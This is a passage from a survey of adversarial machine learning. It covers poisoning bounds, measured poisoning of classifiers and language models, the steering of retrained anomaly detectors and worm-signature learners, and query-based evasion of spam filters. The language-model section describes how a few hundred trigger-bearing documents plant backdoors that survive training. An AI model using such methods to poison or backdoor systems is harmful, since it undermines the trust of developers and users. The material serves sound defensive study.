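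*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary that does not know the test input. The adversary sees the honest sample and adds correctly labelled points, and the learner's error is averaged over D. Although the added labels are correct, a constant number of these points can bring back the logarithmic factor that Hanneke's majority vote and bagging, both improper learners with optimal sample complexity, had eliminated. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, another optimal improper learner, does much worse, with an error that can reach 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1 when the adversary adds as many points as there are honest ones.

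Empirical risk minimization (ERM) keeps its usual guarantee however many correctly labeled points the adversary adds, because the true classifier still makes no training errors. The voting learners are more vulnerable, because an adversary who has seen the sample can make classifiers trained on different parts of the data fail on the same inputs. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner can achieve the optimal rate against this adversary.

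### Measured attacks on classifiers

Experiments on real data have given both better and worse results than these limits suggest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) sought an upper limit on the damage any possible attack could do when a defender deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. They wanted the limit to cover every attack because a defence that stops all known attacks may fail against a new one.

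The method treats training as a game. A program repeatedly finds the most damaging point that the outlier filter would let through, then adjusts the classifier to reduce the damage. This produces an approximate upper bound on the classifier's loss, along with an attack that often comes close to the bound. The bound is valid only if training and test losses on honest data are close and the filter does not remove honest examples that matter.

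In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, adding poison equal to 3% of the honest data raised the test error on a film-review task from 12% to 23%. Two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens and dogs from fish, were more resistant. The paper attributes the difference to the thousands of irrelevant words in the reviews, which give an attacker many ways to build damaging points that do not look like outliers. On the digits, no attack the researchers tried raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the honest data. However, the defense was unrealistically strong because its filter used the true average of each class. When the filter estimated the averages from poisoned data, an attacker with enough poison could shift the filter and do much more damage.

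*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reported stronger attacks. With 1% poisoned training data, they raised the error on the Enron spam data from 3% to 13%, and with 3% they raised it above 20%. They also raised the error on the dog and fish images from 1% to 8%, but still had little effect on the digit images.

The digit classifier did better than the malicious-noise limit because that limit concerns the hardest distribution, and ones and sevens are easy to separate. The spam filter did worse because it did not minimize the number of training mistakes. With enough data, a classifier that did so would lose at most about three percentage points of accuracy to 3% poison, by the same argument as for ERM under malicious noise. Practical linear classifiers minimize a smoother loss instead, because minimizing the number of mistakes directly is computationally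 hard. Under that loss, a few extreme points can outweigh many ordinary ones.

### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

A language model predicts the next token, or word fragment, so it is in effect a classifier with a very large set of labels. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other 36, all smaller models, on half or double that amount.

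Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Here an outsider plants it through the data, without controlling training. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable a model's output became after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to control 0.1% of the largest model's data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model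 further on a smaller data set. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

This does not contradict the theorems on malicious noise, which concern average error over D. To change the label of an input that is common in honest data, the attacker must add about as many examples of it as the honest data contains, and that number grows with the data set. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in honest data, so the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association. The attack hardly changes the average error, and it can succeed with a share of the training data far below any limit in the theorems. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and no theorem yet derives the figure of 250.

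Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation from a model simple enough to solve exactly. They calculate how strong a trigger must be, measured by how far it shifts the input, when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. As π shrinks, the required strength grows like π^(−1/2) if the network's internal features stay fixed during training, but only like π^(−1/4) if the network learns its features, because it then develops a detector for the trigger. The poisoned fraction fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, which would raise the required strength 4.7-fold under the first rule and 2.2-fold under the second. The theory explains why dilution offers little protection, but it predicts some effect where the experiments found almost none.

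The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies with the planted behaviour and the training method. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a hidden misuse of software tools. In its experiments, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch then made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Their explanation is that, without the clean images, the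 classifier can associate the label "7" with the digits themselves. The clean images contradict that association, so the classifier has to rely on the patch.

Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data weakened their backdoors somewhat, but they did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that poisoning 0.1% or less of the initial training data can have effects that survive clean post-training. These effects were stronger in larger models, although the largest had only 4 billion parameters.

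An attacker must still get documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and co-workers that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training corpus. Under malicious noise, a 0.27% share forces an overall error of only about 0.27%, but it is far more than 250 documents.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. But inspection can miss the poisoning. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers to try to make a language model answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. A model trained on these lists alone showed no sign of this behaviour, but one trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones answered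 72% of such prompts in German. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

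## Anomaly detectors and worm signatures retrained under attack

The limits on malicious noise and targeted poisoning apply to a single round of training. When a system keeps retraining on recent traffic, an attacker can steer it in small steps. Researchers have bounded the effort this takes against a simple anomaly detector, and the number of mistakes an attacker can force on systems that generate signatures for computer worms.

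### Moving a hypersphere

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector that treats each connection as a point in space. The detector computes the mean of its training points and labels as "normal" everything within a fixed distance R of that mean, so the normal region is a disc in two dimensions and a hypersphere in general. It retrains on new traffic, but only on points it has accepted as normal, which is intended to keep attacks out of the training data. It never discards a training point.

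Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recounts that he and his colleagues had built a detector for email viruses without considering that someone might contaminate its training data. He then studied the hypersphere model because it was easier to analyse than that detector.

Suppose an intruder wants the detector to accept a particular packet that lies outside the sphere. The best strategy is to send points where the line from the centre to that packet crosses the sphere's surface. The detector accepts these points because they are just within the limit, and its mean moves towards the packet. The surface moves too, so the intruder can place the next point slightly further out.

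Suppose the attacker must move the centre by D radii, and the detector starts with N clean points and retrains after every new one. The k-th attack point lies one radius, R, from the mean and is one of N + k points, so it moves the centre by R/(N + k). Over M attack points, these steps add up to at most ln(1 + M/N) radii, so the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points.

With N = 1,000 and D = 3, this comes to about 19,100 points, with about 1,700 for the first radius, 4,700 for the second and 12,700 for the third. Each radius takes about 2.7 times as many points as the one before, because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average and make the centre harder to move.

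Without the clean points, the bound is only e^(D − 1), or about 7.4 points for three radii. The best attack in that case takes 11 points, because its steps are 1 radius, 1/2 of a radius, 1/3 of a radius and so on.

The attacker also needs more points if the attack is spread over fewer rounds of retraining. All the points sent between two rounds land on the same surface, and no number of them can move the centre by a full radius. Nelson showed that dividing the points among the rounds is equivalent to stacking blocks so that they reach as far as possible over an edge. With T rounds, the attacker needs at least N((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1) points. For the same N and D, that is about 34,400 points over ten rounds and 255,000 over four.

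These bounds are for an attacker who knows the detector's exact state and sends all the traffic the detector receives once the attack begins. A weaker attacker would need at least as many points. Nelson considered the result encouraging but called the assumption of total control unrealistic. He also pointed out that the detector becomes less able to adapt as its data accumulates. If ordinary traffic shifts after the detector has stored a million points, it needs nine million new ones to move its centre 90% of the way to the new mean, so the accumulated data that slows an attacker also defeats the purpose of retraining.

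### Discarding old data

A practical detector therefore keeps only a limited number of points. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended the analysis to a detector that always holds n points and removes one whenever it adds another. Each attack point moves the centre by 1/n of the detector's radius, however many came before. With n = 1,000, moving the centre three radii takes 3,000 points, compared with 19,100 if the detector kept every point, and each further radius takes another 1,000.

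This exact result applies when the detector subtracts a copy of the current mean to make room for each new point. Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also considered removing the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still progressed at a steady rate, and it went faster when the data had more dimensions.

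They also tested this last rule on web requests recorded at a German research institute, using 20 kinds of exploit from a standard penetration-testing toolkit. The detector started with 250 harmless requests. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the training points to get an exploit accepted.

The exponential bound would have given little protection against these exploits even if the detector had kept all its data. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere of a detector trained on 1,000 requests. For the furthest exploit, the bound is about 196 points if the detector keeps all its data and 179 if it keeps only the latest 1,000 requests. The two formulas differ greatly only when the distance D is large, so a designer who relies on exponential growth needs to check first that real attacks are far from normal traffic.

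Honest traffic provides better protection. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the points and the rest are honest, with a mean that stays at the original centre. When the centre has moved D radii, each attack point pushes it outwards by 1/n of a radius, while each honest point pulls it back by D/n radii on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the centre never moves further than ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. This bound has the same form as the smallest error a learner can guarantee under malicious noise, but it measures distance.

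An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and moving it by three radii would take 75% of the traffic. For the 20 exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker needs between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic. They argued that this could be impractical on a busy site. On a quiet server, the same share might take only a few hundred requests.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, a displaced sphere starts to reject some of them, and a rejected point no longer pulls the centre back. An attacker who pushes the sphere far enough can then move it quickly. Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed monitoring the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a threshold α, the system restores an earlier safe state and stops retraining. The limit on the average displacement then becomes

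(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this raises the limit from 0.053 radii to only 0.058. In a simulation with one exploit, the theory predicted that an attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

This close agreement supports the formula, but the defence depends on conditions an operator may be unable to ensure. To measure false alarms, the operator needs to know which rejected requests were harmless. An attacker who cannot get an intrusion accepted might still deliberately trigger the threshold to stop the detector from adapting. The analysis also assumes that the mean of honest traffic stays fixed, although the detector is retrained because that traffic changes.

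### Worm signatures and misleading samples

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in network software. It can spread faster than an analyst can write a signature, so in the early 2000s researchers began building systems that learn signatures automatically. These systems collect samples of worm traffic and look for byte patterns the samples share. The signature is usually a conjunction, which labels traffic as a worm only if every pattern in a list is present. A signature for the Lion worm, for example, requires two short byte strings.

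Worm authors can encrypt or rearrange most of their code so that every copy looks different, but certain bytes must stay the same to trigger the flaw that the worm exploits. A learner that finds those bytes has a signature that works against every copy. Polygraph, a system from 2005, used this idea.

Researchers had already shown that an attacker could mislead Polygraph by getting harmless traffic labelled as worm samples. A defender can prevent this by running suspicious traffic on a monitored machine and keeping only samples that take control of it. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that learning can still fail when every label is correct, because the worm's author decides what else each sample contains.

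In the "dropped red herring" attack, every copy of the worm initially carries useless byte patterns as well as the necessary ones. The learner finds all these patterns in every sample and includes them in the signature. The attacker then releases copies that lack one useless pattern, and the signature misses them all. When the learner receives such a copy, it removes that pattern from the signature, and the attacker drops another. With 400 useless patterns, the signature misses every new copy until the learner has collected 400 samples.

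This attack requires the worm to detect when a new signature has appeared. In a simpler version, the worm includes each of α useless patterns in each copy with probability p. After s samples, about αp^s of these patterns have appeared in every sample and so remain in the signature. The signature then misses a share 1 − p^(αp^s) of new copies. With 400 patterns and p = 0.995, it misses about 85% of new copies after 10 samples, 52% after 200 and 1% after 1,000. Newsome and colleagues implemented this attack with a real exploit against a web server, and Polygraph's measured miss rates matched the formula. The 400 patterns fitted into 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway.

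They also simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines while the learner watched 1,000 internet addresses. The simulation favoured the defender, because every sample had the correct label and new signatures reached all machines instantly. Between samples, the worm infected about a thousandth of the remaining machines. If the learner needed five samples, the worm infected about 5,000 machines, or 0.5%. It infected 33% of the machines with dropped red herrings and 30.5% with the random version.

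Polygraph could also use a Bayesian learner, which adds up evidence from many patterns instead of requiring all of them. Red herrings fail against this learner if it sets its alarm threshold by looking at harmless traffic, since useless patterns only make the worm look more suspicious. Newsome and colleagues found a different attack that works, in which the attacker chooses patterns that occur together in a small share of harmless requests, perhaps 5%, and puts a random selection of them in each copy of the worm. The learner comes to treat these patterns as evidence of a worm. Harmless requests that contain the full set can then look more suspicious than the worm, so even with more samples the learner must either block those requests or let every copy of the worm through.

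### Counting mistakes

These attacks exploit particular learners, so a better learner might avoid them. PAC theory cannot be used to settle this, because the worm's author chooses each sample after seeing the current signature. The mistake-bound model, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, makes no assumption about how inputs are distributed. The learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts a label for each, finds out the correct one and may then update its classifier. The adversary can choose any sequence of inputs and labels that some classifier in the concept class fits perfectly. A mistake bound limits the learner's total number of errors over the sequence, however long it is.

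A simple learner achieves such a bound. It keeps every classifier that agrees with the labels so far and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining classifiers, so a learner that starts with N classifiers makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With a million candidate signatures, it makes at most 19.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, used this model to derive limits for all signature learners of this kind. They suppose that the true signature consists of n byte patterns. For each one, the attacker can create a "reflecting set" of r patterns, containing the true one and r − 1 others that the learner cannot distinguish from it in advance. This gives r^n possible signatures.

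If there are n patterns to learn and r candidates for each, the attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. The attacker sends a sample that contains half of the remaining candidates for one pattern and all the candidates for the others. The true pattern turns out to be in the missing half if the learner labels the sample "worm", and in the half that was present if the learner labels it "harmless". Either way the learner is wrong and half of the candidates remain, so the attacker can repeat this about log₂ r times for each pattern. A randomized learner can guess correctly half the time, which halves the bound.

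Much higher bounds apply to learners that must never make one kind of mistake. A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to keep every pattern in its signature until a worm sample shows that the pattern is unnecessary. The attacker can drop the n(r − 1) useless patterns one at a time, as in the dropped red herring attack, and cause a miss each time. A learner that must never miss a worm has to flag anything that matches any remaining candidate. The attacker can send harmless samples that each match a single false candidate, and each false alarm eliminates only that candidate.

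For a signature with five true patterns and 80 useless ones resembling each of them, n is 5, r is 81, and there are 400 useless patterns in all:

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | For n = 5, r = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | n log r | about 30 |
| Randomized | ½ n log r, on average | about 15 |
| No false alarms allowed | n(r − 1) misses | 400 |
| No misses allowed | r^n − 1 false alarms | 3.5 billion |

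Allowing a few errors lowers the fourth bound much more than the third. With a budget of t false alarms, the third bound becomes (n − t)(r − 1), which is still 320 when t = 1. With a budget of t misses, the fourth becomes r^(n/(t + 1)) − 1, which falls to about 59,000 when t = 1. Venkataraman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of learner to worm samples containing far more information about the signature than harmless ones.

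The majority-vote learner makes the fewest possible mistakes, but it would have to track 3.5 billion signatures. An efficient algorithm called Winnow makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes, which is not much worse. These results imply that much of the damage from red herrings was avoidable. In the simulated outbreak, a learner that missed the worm 30 times would have let it infect about 3% of the machines, compared with 33% for a learner that missed it 400 times. However, the better learner must sometimes risk a false alarm, which operators of intrusion detection systems are reluctant to accept.

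The lower bounds hold even if every label is correct and the learner may use rules more complex than conjunctions. They assume that the attacker knows which features the learner uses, though not exactly how it is tuned. They also assume that the true signature never changes and that the learner updates after every sample. These two assumptions help the defender, because they ensure that a good learner eventually stops making mistakes. If the worm's author can switch to exploiting a different flaw, the count of mistakes starts again.

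A defender can escape the bounds in two ways. The first is to use features for which the attacker cannot find a reflecting set. The second is to require correct labels only for worms and for harmless traffic that regularly occurs on the network, so that mistakes on artificial harmless samples do not count. In the second case, the bound depends on the overlap ratio d, the largest share of the true patterns that occur together in normal traffic. For learners that use linear rules, it falls to the logarithm of r to base 1/d. In the example, that is about 6 mistakes if normal traffic never contains more than half of the true patterns together. A lower bound this small no longer supports the general argument that learning must fail, but it does not prove that any learner makes so few mistakes.

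### The Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension is a more precise measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force than the number of classifiers. It plays the same role for mistake bounds as the VC dimension does for PAC learning, but it allows the adversary to choose each point after seeing the labels of the earlier ones, whereas the VC dimension concerns a set of points fixed in advance.

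These choices form a binary tree. Each node holds an input, and its two branches correspond to the two possible labels. The Littlestone dimension L is the greatest depth of a full tree in which each path from the root to a leaf is consistent with at least one classifier in the class. An adversary can force L mistakes by starting at the root of such a tree and, at each node, waiting for the learner's prediction, declaring the other label correct and following that branch.

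A learner can also guarantee at most L mistakes. For each of the two labels, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the set of classifiers that would remain if that label were correct, and it predicts the label with the larger dimension. The two smaller classes cannot both have the same dimension as the current one, because joining their trees under a new root would then make a tree deeper than that dimension allows. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

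The two dimensions can differ greatly even for a very simple class, such as threshold rules on a single suspicion score. These rules have a VC dimension of 1, and a few hundred random examples are enough for an error of 1%. If the score can be any real number, their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the adversary can always present a score halfway between the highest one labelled "normal" and the lowest one labelled "attack". Either label then remains possible, and the class is impossible to learn when the adversary chooses the inputs. If the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,023, there are only 1,024 possible thresholds, and the adversary can force exactly 10 mistakes.

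### Altered inputs in online learning

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies an adversary that both chooses the inputs and disguises them, whereas Littlestone's adversary only chooses them. The learner knows the perturbation map, which defines the altered versions of each clean input that the adversary may submit. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an altered input. After the learner predicts, the adversary reveals a clean input that could have produced the altered one, along with the clean input's label. The adversary can therefore choose the clean input after seeing the prediction.

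In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class correctly labels every permitted alteration of every clean input. Ashkezari defines a version of the Littlestone dimension in which each node of the tree holds two clean inputs that share a permitted alteration, one for the branch labeled 0 and one for the branch labeled 1. For every path, some classifier must correctly label all permitted alterations of the clean inputs along it. The greatest depth of such a tree equals the number of mistakes that the best learner makes. If no alterations are allowed, this depth is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

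In the realizable setting, alterations never increase the number of mistakes, because the classifier that labels every possible alteration correctly also labels the submitted ones correctly. An ordinary online learner can therefore ignore the clean inputs, train on the altered ones and still make at most L mistakes. The number can even fall, because assuming that a perfectly robust classifier exists restricts the adversary. In the extreme case, where any input can be turned into any other, all the labels must be the same, so the learner needs to make at most one mistake.

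That assumption is strong. Without it, Ashkezari compares the learner's mistakes with the robust errors of the best classifier in the class. A classifier makes a robust error whenever some permitted alteration of a clean input would cause it to misclassify. Over T rounds, the best learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds that classifier's robust errors by on the order of √(L′T), where L′ is the new dimension, up to a factor of √(log T). For L′ = 10 and 10,000 rounds, √(L′T) is about 316 mistakes. The total excess has no fixed limit as T grows, though the average per round shrinks.

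A defender may also not know exactly how an attacker can alter inputs. If the true perturbation map is one of a known list of K maps, the learner can run one copy of the algorithm for each map and take a majority vote. It drops each copy that makes a mistake and restarts all the copies when none are left. In the realizable setting, the learner makes at most about (L′ + 1) log K mistakes, where L′ is the dimension for the true map. Doubling the number of possible maps adds only about L′ + 1 mistakes.

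All of these guarantees require someone to tell the learner the correct label after every prediction. The worm learners came close to this because a monitored machine could confirm each infection. The hypersphere detector gets no such correction. It treats every point it accepts as normal, so the attack points it accepts become part of its training data. Many intrusion detectors have a similar problem, since they may never learn that they missed an intrusion. Ashkezari leaves open which classes are learnable with only partial feedback about the labels.

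## Spam filters and the number of probes needed to evade them

An attacker who cannot influence the training data can still experiment on the finished classifier. A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send it test messages and see which ones reach the inbox. Each test is a query, in which the attacker submits an input and learns its label. Theorists have worked out how many queries an attacker needs to evade a filter, and for many simple filters the number is small.

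### The cheapest message that gets through

Almost any filter lets something through, such as a copy of a private letter, but a private letter sells nothing. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a message that passes the filter and stays close to the message the attacker wanted to send. They measure closeness with a cost function. If the ideal message has feature values x*, a disguised message x costs

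a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name might cost more than removing another word. If every price is 1 and the features record which words occur, the cost is the number of words added or removed.

The attacker knows the features but not the filter's weights. It starts with one blocked message and one passing message, and can query the filter on any input. An attack is efficient if it always finds a passing message whose adversarial cost is at most k times the minimum, and if the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages.

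### Linear filters

A linear filter adds up weighted features and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous, a spammer can evade the filter with the least effort by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to effort per unit of change. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold. Changing feature A by one unit removes 2 points and takes an effort of 1, and changing feature B by one unit removes 3 points and takes an effort of 2. Using A alone takes a total effort of 3, using B alone takes 4, and any mixture takes something in between.

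The attacker therefore needs only the relative sizes of the weights. Lowd and Meek's algorithm changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the passing message until the verdict flips. It then uses binary search to find an input very close to the threshold, and measures how far each other feature must move to flip the verdict again. This takes one search per feature and lets the attacker evade the filter with a total change to the blocked message of at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε above zero.

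Most spam filters of the time used Boolean features, which record only whether a word is present. Learning such a filter completely is hard. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. But if all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the passing message and keeps undoing single changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would have more effect than the two weakest current ones combined, so another replacement would be possible.

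Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from a list:

| Attacker's word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
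| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

The median disguise took at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst took 50% more. The table excludes runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's classification (16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy). The filters were strict, blocking 10% of legitimate mail, and a more lenient filter would be easier to evade.

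### Filters with one convex class

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that attackers can efficiently evade any classifier with at least one convex class, if they measure cost as Lowd and Meek do. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both classes of a linear filter are convex, and so is the normal class of a hypersphere detector, which contains the points inside the sphere.

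The easier case is when the set of blocked inputs is convex. The inputs with a cost of at most C form a diamond-like shape around the ideal message, with two corners for each of the D features. If the filter blocks all 2D corners, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked set is convex, so any successful disguise must have a cost above C. If a corner passes, the attacker has a disguise with cost C. The attacker then repeats the test, raising C if every corner was blocked and lowering it if one passed, as in a binary search.

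Suppose a filter uses 100 features, and the attacker knows the size of the smallest change that evades it to within a factor of 1,000. Finding a disguise within 1% of that minimum takes 10 rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 2,000 in all. Getting within 0.1% takes only three more rounds. In general, with D features and L rounds, a refined version of the search needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, and no method can always succeed with fewer than the larger of D and L.

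If the allowed class is convex instead, the disguise that changes the ideal message least need not be at a corner. The attacker can take random walks inside the allowed region and repeatedly cut away the part farther from the ideal message. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of D⁵ queries, or about ten billion for 100 features, so a method that theorists call efficient may still be impractical.

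An attacker who knows the shape of the allowed region needs far fewer queries. If the region is a hypersphere, the attacker can start from one normal point and increase a single feature until the detector raises an alarm, then decrease it until the detector raises another. The midpoint between the two crossings is the sphere's centre for that feature. With 100 features, two searches per feature and 20 queries per search, the attacker learns the whole sphere in about 4,000 queries and can then calculate the disguise that changes the attack least without further queries.

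Learning the whole boundary of a general convex class can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D. Nelson and colleagues avoid this because the attacker needs only one input that is nearly optimal for every classifier consistent with the answers so far, even though those classifiers may disagree almost everywhere else.

The result depends on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance and the blocked class is convex, getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum can take at least

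((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For 100 features, this is about 1.3 million queries to get within twice the minimum. But an attacker who will accept ten times the minimum can use the 200 corners again and needs only a few thousand.

### Easy to learn and easy to evade

These results suggest that a classifier simple enough to learn easily may also be simple enough to evade with few probes. The attacker is also a learner, with some advantages over the defender. Spam may not follow a linear rule, so the defender works in the agnostic setting. A linear filter's verdicts do follow one, so an attacker who copies the filter works in the realizable setting. To get within one percentage point of the best linear rule's error, the defender needs about a hundred times as many examples as the attacker, up to constants. The attacker can also choose the queries, and needs only one spam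 message that gets past the filter.

A low VC dimension alone does not guarantee that an attacker can evade a filter with few probes. Lowd and Meek show this with an impractical filter that blocks every input except two. The class of all such filters has a VC dimension of only 2, yet an attacker who knows only the allowed input that suits them less may have to test exponentially many inputs to find the other.

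### Boundaries that are hard to predict

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for conditions under which evasion must take many queries. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample. After making its queries, the attacker must choose a single rule that alters each input by at most a set distance. The query complexity is the number of queries the attacker needs to have a 99% chance of causing at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

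The lower bound comes from counting. An attacker who receives q yes-or-no answers can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose each rule works against at most a share p of the classifiers that training might have produced. The attacker's chance of success is then at most p·2^q, so reaching 99% takes at least log₂(0.99/p) queries. If p is one in a million, the bound is only 20 queries. A strong guarantee therefore requires a decision boundary with very high entropy, meaning it varies greatly and unpredictably with the training sample.

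Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to two settings. In the first, the data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training example. An attacker who finds the boundary in one place learns almost nothing about where it lies far away, so causing more than a certain share of the possible errors takes a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the learner fitted a straight line to the same data, the attacker could locate it with two binary searches, however many training examples there were.

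In the second setting, the data lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, and a small neural network classifies them with an ellipsoidal boundary. The data look the same from every direction, so the attacker cannot guess which way the ellipsoid is tilted. Głuch and Urbanke prove that evasion requires on the order of d queries in a simplified model of the network's errors, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They expect about d² queries to be enough, because that many numbers describe an ellipsoid. Even if the lower bound holds for the real network, it gives only modest protection, because an attacker could make 500 queries against a 500-dimensional classifier in minutes unless something limited the query rate.

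### A game between filter and spammer

Counting the queries needed to evade a filter assumes that the filter stays fixed, but its owner can anticipate the spammer's response. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which both sides have costs. The filter incurs a cost for each error and, in some applications, for each feature it measures. The spammer incurs a cost for each change to a message and gains a fixed amount when spam gets through, so disguising a message is worthwhile only if the changes cost less than that gain.

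In one model, the spammer finds the easiest way to disguise each spam message so that it gets past an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The filter's owner then replaces the filter with one designed to counter these disguises. For each incoming message, the new filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into that message, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam.

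The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the new filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164. These figures favour the new filter because it moved last, against a spammer who assumed that the filter had not changed.

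Over repeated moves, neither the spammer nor the filter reached a stable strategy. Words that the spammer added to look innocent became evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues thought rough guesses would be available in practice, and left the effect of errors to future work. Suppose their filter is designed for spammers who add at most 20 words, but spammers will add up to 25. The filter makes no allowance for disguises that need more than 20 words, so it does not recognize them. If the limit is set too high instead, the filter treats more legitimate mail as possible spam.

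A spammer can also get past the new filter by adding several more innocent words than necessary. If the ordinary filter would still pass the message after any one added word was removed, the message is not a minimal disguise, so the new filter falls back on the ordinary filter's verdict and lets it through. The spammer faces a similar problem, because a spammer who underestimates the filter's strictness wastes effort on a disguise that fails. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) later criticized the assumptions about the attacker's response in this and similar methods.

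### Raising the number of queries

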